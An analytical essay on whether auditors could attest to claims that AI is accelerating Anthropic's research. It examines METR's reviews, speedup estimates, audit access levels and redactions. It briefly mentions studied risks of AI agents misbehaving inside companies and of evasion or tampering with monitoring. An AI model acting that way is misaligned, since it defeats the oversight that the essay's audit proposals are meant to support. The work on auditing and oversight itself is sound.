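METR's headline conclusion was broader than the AECI estimate. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the baseline period, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders cannot reconstruct how METR got from a range of 1.1 to 2.9 to "about twice".

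It was even harder to determine how much of the acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

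Interviewees gave different explanations for the speedup. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said much the same in public: "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

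The strongest objection I'd expect an outsider to press comes from the history of another laboratory.

 nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained on a large scale to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's trend shows no such change until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of the same training method later.

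METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is compatible with this. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast in October 2026. METR thought AI had by then become the main cause, but OpenAI's trend stayed at its new, steeper slope after 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. So a lasting fast pace is not enough to show that AI is sustaining it. METR may have had better reasons, but as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted them.

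In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. The median in the March survey was four. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls measure how much faster employees think they work, whereas AECI measures progress. Under the conversion rule that Kwa took from Greenblatt, a true twelvefold labour speedup would make progress about 3.9 times as fast with computing power held constant (12^0.55), nearly double METR's estimate. Cotra uses different assumptions and finds that a labour speedup of around 10 is compatible with a doubling of the rate of progress. Because the conversion is so uncertain, the polls can't confirm the AECI estimate.

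### Audit work and research work

None of the three reviews was an assurance engagement, though each resembled a different part of one.

The May review came closest to the usual three-party structure, with Anthropic responsible for a claim and METR examining it. But there were no written criteria for "very low" risk, and METR assessed Anthropic's reasoning as well as whether its conclusion was true. An auditor who found good evidence elsewhere might have given a clean opinion on the conclusion and put most complaints about the survey in a private letter to management. METR's format was more useful to readers, who learned that the conclusion was probably right but that Anthropic had not shown it. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but didn't use it.

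In the second review, METR compared a public statement with a fuller private record and recalculated a figure, both ordinary audit procedures. It did not provide reasonable or limited assurance on the August report, and its finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold would not fit either form of opinion.

The third is more accurately called an expert assessment. It most resembled a direct engagement, because METR produced the measurement itself, but it lacked criteria that would lead another practitioner to a similar answer, as the range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows. It also wasn't an agreed-upon procedures engagement, because METR did much more than list factual results.

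An ordinary audit team could have made some of METR's findings, as this classification of them suggests.

| Finding | Check that would reveal it | Would an ordinary audit catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Trace the summary back to each response | Yes |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" | Compare the report with the questionnaire | Yes |
| Anthropic followed up only with the five | Inspect the record of changed answers | Yes |
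| The lowest option covered everything below 50% | Compare the options with the claim of "very low" risk | Probably |
| The public wording omitted a private doubt | Read the two versions together | Yes |
| One indicator implied 1.97 | Recalculate it from the private figures | The arithmetic, but not whether the indicator was a good one |
| Partial automation could also be dangerous | Work through how AI research might speed up | No |
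| The AECI slope depends on the assumed difficulty scale | Refit the model under other assumptions | No, without specialist statisticians |
| AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Weigh interviews and technical records against rival causes | No |

An auditor would also want to make two checks that METR's design left out. METR did not run the unreleased models, so the auditor would want to rerun a sample of the benchmarks or watch Anthropic do so. The auditor would also compare the list of models with training records, because the later slope depends on few models and omitting one weak model could steepen it.

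A practitioner could hire researchers to cover the specialist rows of the table, but would still be responsible for their conclusions. That responsibility is manageable for the slope if everyone agrees on a difficulty scale beforehand. For the 80% figure, the practitioner would be signing a judgement that Anthropic's own researchers could not agree on.

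## What could an attested speedup figure certify, and what could it not?

A reader could draw at least five conclusions from the statement "Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before." Each needs different evidence, and a practitioner could attest to only some of them.

| What a reader may conclude | Evidence needed | Engagement that could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic is right | Scores, dates and the calculation | Agreed-upon procedures or reasonable assurance |
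| The developer followed its stated method | Rules fixed in advance, a complete list of models, test logs | Reasonable assurance |
| The models really improved that much faster | Reasons to think the index measures capability evenly and the reference period is fair | Reasonable assurance on the index under its own rules; an expert assessment for anything broader |
| AI caused the speedup | Records of hiring, computing power and AI use, plus an agreed causal model | Assurance on the records, none on the cause |
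| The speedup will continue, or is dangerous | A forecast with stated assumptions, and separate evidence about harm | Limited assurance on the assumptions, none on the outcome |

### Arithmetic and method

The arithmetic is easy to check, since 1.9 is the ratio of two slopes (29 points a year divided by 15). A practitioner could refit both lines from a table of scores and dates and report the result without giving an opinion.

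Checking the method takes more work, because small choices about the data can change the slope. Suppose a developer dates its older models by public release but its newest by when staff could first use it, two months earlier. If the later line would otherwise cover a year, it now covers ten months, and its slope is 20% steeper. The rules also have to define what counts as a separate model. dprkay noticed that two unreleased models on METR's chart share dates with public ones, and infers that each pair is two versions of one model. The scores within a pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

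With written rules, a practitioner could give reasonable assurance that the developer had followed them. It is harder to judge whether 1.9 is a good estimate. Auditors handle similar questions under ISA 540, the international standard on accounting estimates, which covers figures that nobody can observe directly, such as a bank's expected loan losses. The auditor can test how the company made the estimate, produce an independent estimate or range, or look at what happened afterwards.

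No later event will reveal how fast Anthropic's models actually improved in 2026, whereas a bank's auditor can wait to see which borrowers default. A practitioner would therefore have to rely on a range. METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and if the practitioner found all of them reasonable, 1.9 would pass, but so would 1.2 or 2.8. A clean opinion would certify only that the developer had picked a defensible number. ISA 540 also requires the auditor to judge whether the company has disclosed the uncertainty properly, and for a speedup figure that disclosure would be more useful than the opinion.

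### Faster than when?

A ratio of two slopes depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. Anthropic's policy sets a stricter baseline than METR's because it takes account of the fastest extended progress on the company's record. If the index had once climbed 18 points a year for three model generations, the recent rise of 29 points a year would be a speedup of 1.6.

Even when an attested figure is given with its dates, it may also be an average over the later period rather than the current pace. For example, eight months at 1.5 times the old pace and four months at 2.7 times average out to 1.9 times. dprkay suspects a milder change, from about 1.5 for much of 2026 to about 2 only recently. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speedup at 1.5 or more.

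### Faster at what?

METR's time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time) have the same problem of unequal steps as AECI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

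The rate of improvement can still be more reliable than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

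These results are compatible. ErnestScribbler's check suggests that errors in timing people have little effect on the doubling time, and Fithian's analysis suggests that a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress in difficulty. A practitioner could attest under fixed rules that the doubling time is robust to timing errors, but would need a specialist's judgement on whether it reflects steady progress in difficulty.

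As benchmarks saturate, developers bring in harder ones. dprkay suggests this may help produce straight lines on capability charts, since people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. A rule fixed in advance for adding and retiring tests would stop a developer from choosing tests that make its trend look better.

Much research consists of deciding what to try and when to give up, which benchmarks mostly leave out. METR limited its headline judgement to well-specified tasks, where success is clear. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the less well-specified work through what it calls shadow evaluations. The researchers gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. That paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as they would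 a conference submission.

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for each of two papers. It did all the engineering without human help, including debugging the machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors found its early ideas reasonable and much like their own first attempts, but it dropped those ideas after small, weak tests and settled on narrow negative findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, it mostly added caveats. It spent less than half of its model budget on each paper. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

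Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. The results measure open-ended ability at one date, not how fast it was improving, so it could have been doubling every few months and still have earned a 2 in the summer of 2026.

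They do give a reason not to generalize a benchmark speedup to all research. It is unclear how much that matters for the pace of AI. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the developers knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. A laboratory might make substantial progress with people supplying the ideas and agents doing the engineering. A practitioner could attest to 1.9 on the index, provided the same sentence included the words "on well-specified tasks".

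### From faster progress to faster researchers

Many readers want to know how much more work researchers are getting done, and some calculate it from the progress speedup. Cotra argues that if AI is doubling the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding researchers up by much more than a factor of two.

Model capabilities grow because developers use more computing power in training and because they find better algorithms. Let *c* be the old yearly growth from training compute and *a* the old yearly growth from algorithms, both on a logarithmic scale so that they add up. The old pace is *a* + *c*. If the total now grows *s* times as fast and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth, which comes to *s*(*a* + *c*) − *c*. Dividing by *a* gives the speedup in algorithmic progress:

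*s* + (*s* − 1)*c*/*a*

If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, speeding up overall progress by a factor of *s* requires speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2*s* − 1. Doubling the overall rate therefore requires tripling the algorithmic rate. Cotra's range for the algorithmic speedup needed for a doubling is about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a ratio of compute's contribution to algorithms' contribution (*c*/*a*) between 0.5 and 1.

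The second step converts the algorithmic speedup into a labour speedup. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so doubling their labour doesn't double their discoveries. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stays on its old path, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. The labour speedup is therefore (2*s* − 1)².

| Progress speedup | Algorithmic speedup | Labour speedup |
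|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (METR's lower limit) | 2.0 | 4 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2.8 (METR's upper limit) | 4.6 | 21 |

The top of METR's confidence interval is less than twice the bottom, but the highest corresponding labour speedup is more than five times the lowest. METR's alternative analyses give a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, which would become a labour speedup of 1.4 to 23. A speedup of 1.4 would make AI a modest convenience, while 23 would let a researcher do a month's work in little more than a day.

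Changing the assumptions moves the middle of the table as well. For a progress speedup of 1.9:

- If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, the labour speedup falls from 8 to 5.5. If compute contributed twice as much as algorithms, it rises to about 14.
- If labour has a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, it falls to 6.5.
- If experiment compute had also grown to twice the level that its old trend would have reached, it falls to about 4.
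- If a new training method or better data produced some of the gain, the researchers need less of a speedup to explain the rest.

However, Cotra argues that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need a growing boost just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that doubling the pace takes a labour speedup of roughly 10, but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

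Cotra, like Redwood Research, uses "speedup" to mean that everything a researcher does gets faster, including thinking and reading. A tenfold speedup of this kind is worth more than nine extra colleagues.

As with the conversion from lines of code, a practitioner could check the calculation and some of the inputs, such as growth in experiment compute, but not the formula. The formula's equal weights come from a simplified economic model that a practitioner could not confirm from company records.

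### How much of it is AI?

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The pace rose by 0.9 times its old value, so AI's share of the increase is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and AI alone would have produced a speedup of about 1.7.

This calculation assumes that the causes' effects add together. If they multiply, as they would if AI made a larger staff more productive, the speedup from AI is 1.9 divided by the 1.18 that the other causes would have produced alone, or 1.6. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the 80%, but written criteria would have to specify one method.

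The larger dispute is over which gains to attribute to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become much faster would buy more computing power. Counting that extra compute as a separate cause cuts AI's share to below half. Tadepalli uses the same rule from Greenblatt as Kwa, with a weight of 0.55 on labour. If labour and research compute rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% reduces AI's share to 44%, and AI alone would then give a speedup of 1.4.

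METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out compute as an explanation, because experiments use it too. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But steady fourfold annual growth was already part of the old trend, so only faster growth could explain an acceleration. A practitioner could establish whether spending grew faster by examining ledgers and chip-usage logs, after separating research from the cost of serving customers.

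The records would not settle whether to credit AI with the gains from the extra chips. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the chips, so AI could be credited with the gains from both. Credit could also be divided among the inputs that directly produced the gains, which would give the chips their own share. Both methods are sensible, and the choice between them can determine whether AI's share is more or less than half.

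Public readers are in an even worse position, because they cannot argue against an alternative explanation that has been redacted. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it. dprkay points to one Anthropic researcher whose preferred explanation was a non-AI factor that the company redacted.

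### Could an auditor say that a threshold of 2 had been crossed?

People have drawn different conclusions about Anthropic's own threshold from largely overlapping evidence. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its stock offering filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already met it. Cotra interprets METR's later assessment to mean that Anthropic has crossed it.

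A practitioner could say whether the index, calculated by fixed rules, had risen more than twice as fast as before. In October it had not, since 1.9 is below 2. It would be much harder to give reasonable assurance on whether capabilities themselves were improving more than twice as fast. METR's lower limit is 21% below its estimate and its upper limit is 47% above. If those proportions held for other values, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the whole interval lay above 2, and fall to about 1.4 before the whole interval lay below 2. Between those values the practitioner couldn't give a clean opinion. This calculation ignores the choice of difficulty scale.

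Anthropic's policy doesn't require that much certainty. The threshold is met if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling, and the link to automation only has to be plausible. A practitioner might therefore be unable to certify that progress had doubled even when the policy already required Anthropic to treat the threshold as met. A refusal to certify is not evidence that the developer is safely below the threshold. The practitioner could more usefully attest to whether Anthropic's staff used the baseline in the policy, considered all the internal estimates, and recorded the reasons for their decision.

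### Will it continue, and is it dangerous?

"Expect" makes part of the threshold a forecast. The IAASB has a standard for forecasts, ISAE 3400, which it wrote for financial information such as projected profits. Under that standard, the practitioner gives a negative conclusion on whether the assumptions are a reasonable basis for the forecast, and an opinion on whether the company prepared the forecast properly from them. The practitioner can't give an opinion on whether the forecast will come true. Borrowed for a speedup, the report might read:

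> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that these assumptions are not a reasonable basis for the forecast. In our opinion, the company has prepared the forecast properly from them. Actual progress is likely to differ from the forecast, and the difference may be material.

ISAE 3400 also distinguishes forecasts, which describe what managers expect, from projections, which describe what would follow from hypothetical assumptions. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is a projection, since it assumes that acceleration compounds and Cotra calls it naive. A practitioner could check the calculation and whether its assumptions were clearly unrealistic, but would not need to find evidence that they would hold.

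For an actual forecast, the practitioner would have to examine possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) relays METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. dprkay suggests that cost could be a bottleneck. On OpenAI's chart, daily computing use by a researcher at the 90th percentile seems to have doubled between July 10 and August 15, to about $7,500 at customer prices. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay sees room for only a few more doublings.

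An accountant is even less qualified to judge whether a speedup is dangerous, and agreeing on the number would not settle that question. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR (2025) surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on general questions. They gave probabilities for four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The specialists' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

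METR then asked both groups to assume that AI progress had become three times as fast. Both raised their estimates, but a gap between them remained. This result is only suggestive, because there were only 18 participants and some seem to have understood the questions differently. Still, an attested speedup of 3 would have given the two groups no information beyond what METR had already asked them to assume.

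### False authority

If a practitioner can sign only the narrow claims, the signature might do harm by making the broad ones look official. The coverage of METR's assessment supports this worry. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story opened with the doubling and mentioned the limit to "well specified tasks" only several paragraphs later. An accounting firm's name on the figure could only have made that opening sound more certain. The experiments on sustainability reports also support the worry, since many participants could not say what level of assurance they had just read about.

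A developer could mislead readers without lying. It could pay for an opinion on its line count, put the word "assured" in a headline about acceleration, and let readers infer that the acceleration had been assured. The practitioner could object to the developer's announcement if it conflicted with the opinion, but has no power over how a newspaper or an investor summarizes it.

The case for attesting to narrow facts anyway is that people argue better when they agree on some facts. Tadepalli accepted METR's finding that progress had sped up but disputed the cause. dprkay fitted other lines to the points on the same chart. Neither could have done this with a vague claim like "AI is a major factor". When Redwood Research criticized Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure, it asked for equally basic facts, such as the wording of the survey question and how long people had spent answering it.

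Developers also influence which narrow facts become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. None of them is a speedup, but the breakdown of computing power would help with the dispute Tadepalli raised, and an accountant could test it against usage logs.

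On balance the narrow attestation is worth having, provided that nobody can quote the number without its limits. Specialists will look up the criteria, but most readers will see one sentence, so the exclusions have to be in it or directly after it. For the October figure, that could be:

> Under the company's published rules, its capability index rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as from March 2024 to October 2025. Other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. We did not examine whether AI caused the increase, whether it extends to open-ended research, or whether it will last.

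## How much access would an auditor need, and what could stay secret?

The records that show how fast a developer's research is progressing often also reveal its methods. An auditor therefore has to see some of the company's most closely guarded information, though how much depends on the claim. Checking a count of merged lines of code requires access to a few systems, while judging how much AI sped up the research could require access to most of the company's research records.

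### The evidence behind each metric

To check the share of code that AI writes, the practitioner needs the merge history of every repository, the agents' session logs and the attribution software, but doesn't need to read most of the code. In the example with 40,000 merged changes, the practitioner reads 400 (1%) in full and needs only the size, date and authorship label of the rest. Even that 1% is sensitive, because an engineer's prompts to an agent can describe an unpublished training method.

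To check code per engineer, an auditor would also need staff records going back to the baseline. Anthropic's chart of code contributed per person runs from the second quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2026, so the auditor would have to establish who counted as a contributor in each of 21 quarters.

For a staff survey, the evidence is the questionnaire, the list of people invited, every raw answer and any later messages to respondents. METR could assess Anthropic's follow-up with five respondents only because Anthropic shared its notes. A practitioner might also want to ask some respondents whether the recorded answers are theirs, which is awkward if the developer promised anonymity. The developer could avoid this problem by telling staff beforehand that an outsider may contact them.

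To check a capability trend, an auditor would need each model's score on each benchmark, the date when staff could first use each model, a list of every model trained, and a way to rerun some of the tests. Evaluators often get less. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of the AI R&D Intel team, all supplied by Anthropic. METR could also send tasks to the model for ten business days, and it ran a small number of its own tests. An auditor in that position could check calculations based on the 212 scores but would have to trust that most of the scores were accurate.

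An auditor would need ledgers, payroll and logs of how the company used its chips to check claims about spending. Checking attribution would also require interviews, since no log records why a research team changed its approach. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, explained the value of interviews in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026): "They help you find your blind spots." The IAASB's guidance suggests that practitioners ask the company in advance for unrestricted access to anyone whose evidence they consider necessary.

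### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of AI companies. Each level adds to the access auditors get at the one before. The levels are designed for claims about safety and security, not productivity, and several contributors work for organisations, including METR, that do such assessments.

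| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What an auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, some private documents, interviews with key staff | "We found no evidence" of a particular dangerous ability in one system | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to models' internals, samples of training logs, compute allocation records, interviews across departments | The company's own evaluations can be reproduced, and it followed its release process | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
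| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models, constant monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections by several teams | The company complied, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

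Brundage and colleagues label AAL-1 "limited assurance", which is easily confused with the accounting term. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues concede that this would not count as an audit by some other fields' standards. An accountant giving limited assurance must at least have written criteria and some evidence beyond staff's answers.

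The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

The levels describe how well an auditor knows a whole company. A productivity figure is much narrower, so an auditor could examine a few systems closely and ignore the rest. To give reasonable assurance on the 80% code claim, they would sample logs and reproduce the company's results, as at AAL-2, without looking inside a model.

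For the capability trend, an auditor would also need to check that the developer hasn't left out a weak model, which could steepen the slope. Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to catch undisclosed training runs only at AAL-3, by accounting for the company's computing power. Suppose a developer's chips ran for 100 million hours in a year, and its list of training runs, experiments and customer services accounts for 97 million. If the smallest model that the criteria cover takes 5 million hours to train, the remaining 3 million are too few to have trained one. If the list accounted for only 90 million, the developer could have left out two such models. The practitioner would still have to test whether the developer had described the listed hours correctly.

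METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was close to AAL-1. METR's autumn assessment of acceleration at Anthropic matched AAL-2 in length, interviews and compute data, but METR didn't run the unreleased models, so it could not reproduce their scores.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

Terms of access changed quickly during 2026, and a developer's power over publication varied as much as the access itself.

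| Engagement | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review at Anthropic, spring | A private supplement, plus evidence from an earlier review | General veto, which Anthropic did not use |
| METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Benchmark scores, questionnaire, one interview, ten business days with the model | Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary; METR signed off the final text |
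| METR's acceleration assessment, August to October | Internal research data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced October 15 | Employee-like access for six people | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 16 | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
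| Transluce at OpenAI, starting in December | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The spring review drew on both the survey material and evidence from earlier work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the earlier evidence included a version of another Anthropic report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

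Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the employee-like access and compared METR's team to bank examiners who work inside a bank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave the team company equipment and a workspace. METR's staff do work inside the company as examiners would, but bank examiners can demand records by law and normally keep their reports confidential, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's consent and publishes what it finds. METR published the acceleration assessment three weeks after the announcement, but under the broader right to redact anything non-public.

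In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a narrower programme, in which four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. OpenAI's description does not list research productivity among the subjects to be assessed.

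In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research reports a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

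Critics told NPR that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also said no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says OpenAI appears to be retreating from the September pledge.

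An auditor could check a count of AI-written code without access to the company's Slack messages. Those messages would be much more useful for finding out whether managers had pressed staff to raise the number. Letting the company approve interviewees in advance is a more serious problem than withholding Slack, because an employee who knows about such pressure may not be on the approved list, and asking permission to interview them could reveal that they had come forward.

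### What Anthropic redacted

The autumn acceleration assessment is the fullest test of these arrangements. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's published table of what it saw lists the withheld material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, in line with the transparency approach it published on October 14. But METR could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

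Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the confidential details could help other AI companies move faster. In its October update, Anthropic had given two general reasons for secrecy: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

The defence is reasonable for this kind of evidence. If a rival learned which stage of training had improved most, it would know where to invest even without learning the method. If AI is already advancing dangerously fast, the spread of such knowledge would also be bad for safety. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

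Outside reviews do not always require heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. The report covered the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, and evidence of that can embarrass a developer. Developers will probably always have more to hide in productivity reviews, because evidence about research speed can help their competitors.

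Brinsa complains that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He also thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. That inference is doubtful, since METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

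Mowshowitz also thinks Congress should see the full report, and backs the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. This is the better answer to Anthropic's defence, because the fear of helping other developers is a reason to keep evidence from the public, which includes those developers, but a much weaker reason to keep it from legislators or regulators who can protect it.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check would have covered how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Compute allocation is one of the three measurements that Anthropic proposes developers report, and the company has published a snapshot of its own figures, but METR's assessment does not verify how Anthropic allocates its compute.

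### When secrecy becomes a scope limitation

A scope limitation exists when the practitioner needed evidence and couldn't get it. Withholding evidence from readers doesn't create one if the practitioner saw it. Auditors of annual accounts, for example, don't publish the contracts and bank records behind their opinions, and their audits are still considered complete. By this test, Anthropic's redactions were not a scope limitation, because METR had examined the redacted material.

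This secrecy still leaves readers less able to interpret the result than it would in an ordinary audit. Readers of audited accounts know the accounting rules, so they can tell what the figures are supposed to mean. They would be in much the same position if told that AI wrote 80% of merged code under a published counting rule, even if the logs stayed secret. METR had no such rule for judging that progress had about doubled, so readers could follow its reasoning only by seeing the evidence. A developer therefore has to disclose less when the written criteria are better.

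Withholding a fact from readers can also make a claim misleading. If a developer published a speedup of 1.9 but did not disclose that other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, the practitioner would treat this as a material omission. The developer would have to disclose the range or accept a modified conclusion, even if it had cooperated fully with the practitioner.

Whether an auditor could do without the dropped check depends on the claim. The split between capabilities and safety has no bearing on the slope of a capability index, so an auditor attesting to the slope wouldn't need it. But a claim like "we spend a fifth of our compute on safety" is about that split, and an auditor without access to it would have to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

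Timing would also matter, because a practitioner needs a reasonable justification to accept a change of terms midway through an engagement. Concern about a genuine security problem might qualify, but a wish to avoid an unwelcome result would not. The practitioner would therefore need to know why the company wanted to drop the check before agreeing.

METR didn't ask to run the unreleased models, so the fact that it didn't run them wasn't a scope limitation either. But a practitioner who needed to rerun benchmarks to rely on the scores would have to ask, and a refusal would be a scope limitation.

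### Who could see the full report

The international code of ethics for accountants already bars them from disclosing a client's confidential information without permission, unless the law or professional rules require or allow it. This duty continues after the engagement ends. The code also bars accountants from using the information to benefit themselves or anyone else.

An auditor's duty of confidentiality works well for a sales figure that becomes public a month later. A training method could stay valuable for much longer, and a specialist who has learned that it works can't forget it when advising the next client. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. An auditor would have to check these summaries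 against some of the originals, especially if the developer's own model had written them.

Another option is to write two reports, a long one for a limited audience and a short one for the public. Security audits already work this way, with SOC 2 reports for customers and SOC 3 reports for everyone else. The short report is more credible because some outsiders can read the long one and complain if the two don't match.

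An AI developer would have to decide who those outsiders are. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can question OpenAI's management but is part of OpenAI's governance. Large investors are more independent, but few would want a listed company to privately give them information that could move its share price, because they would have to keep it confidential and could not trade on it.

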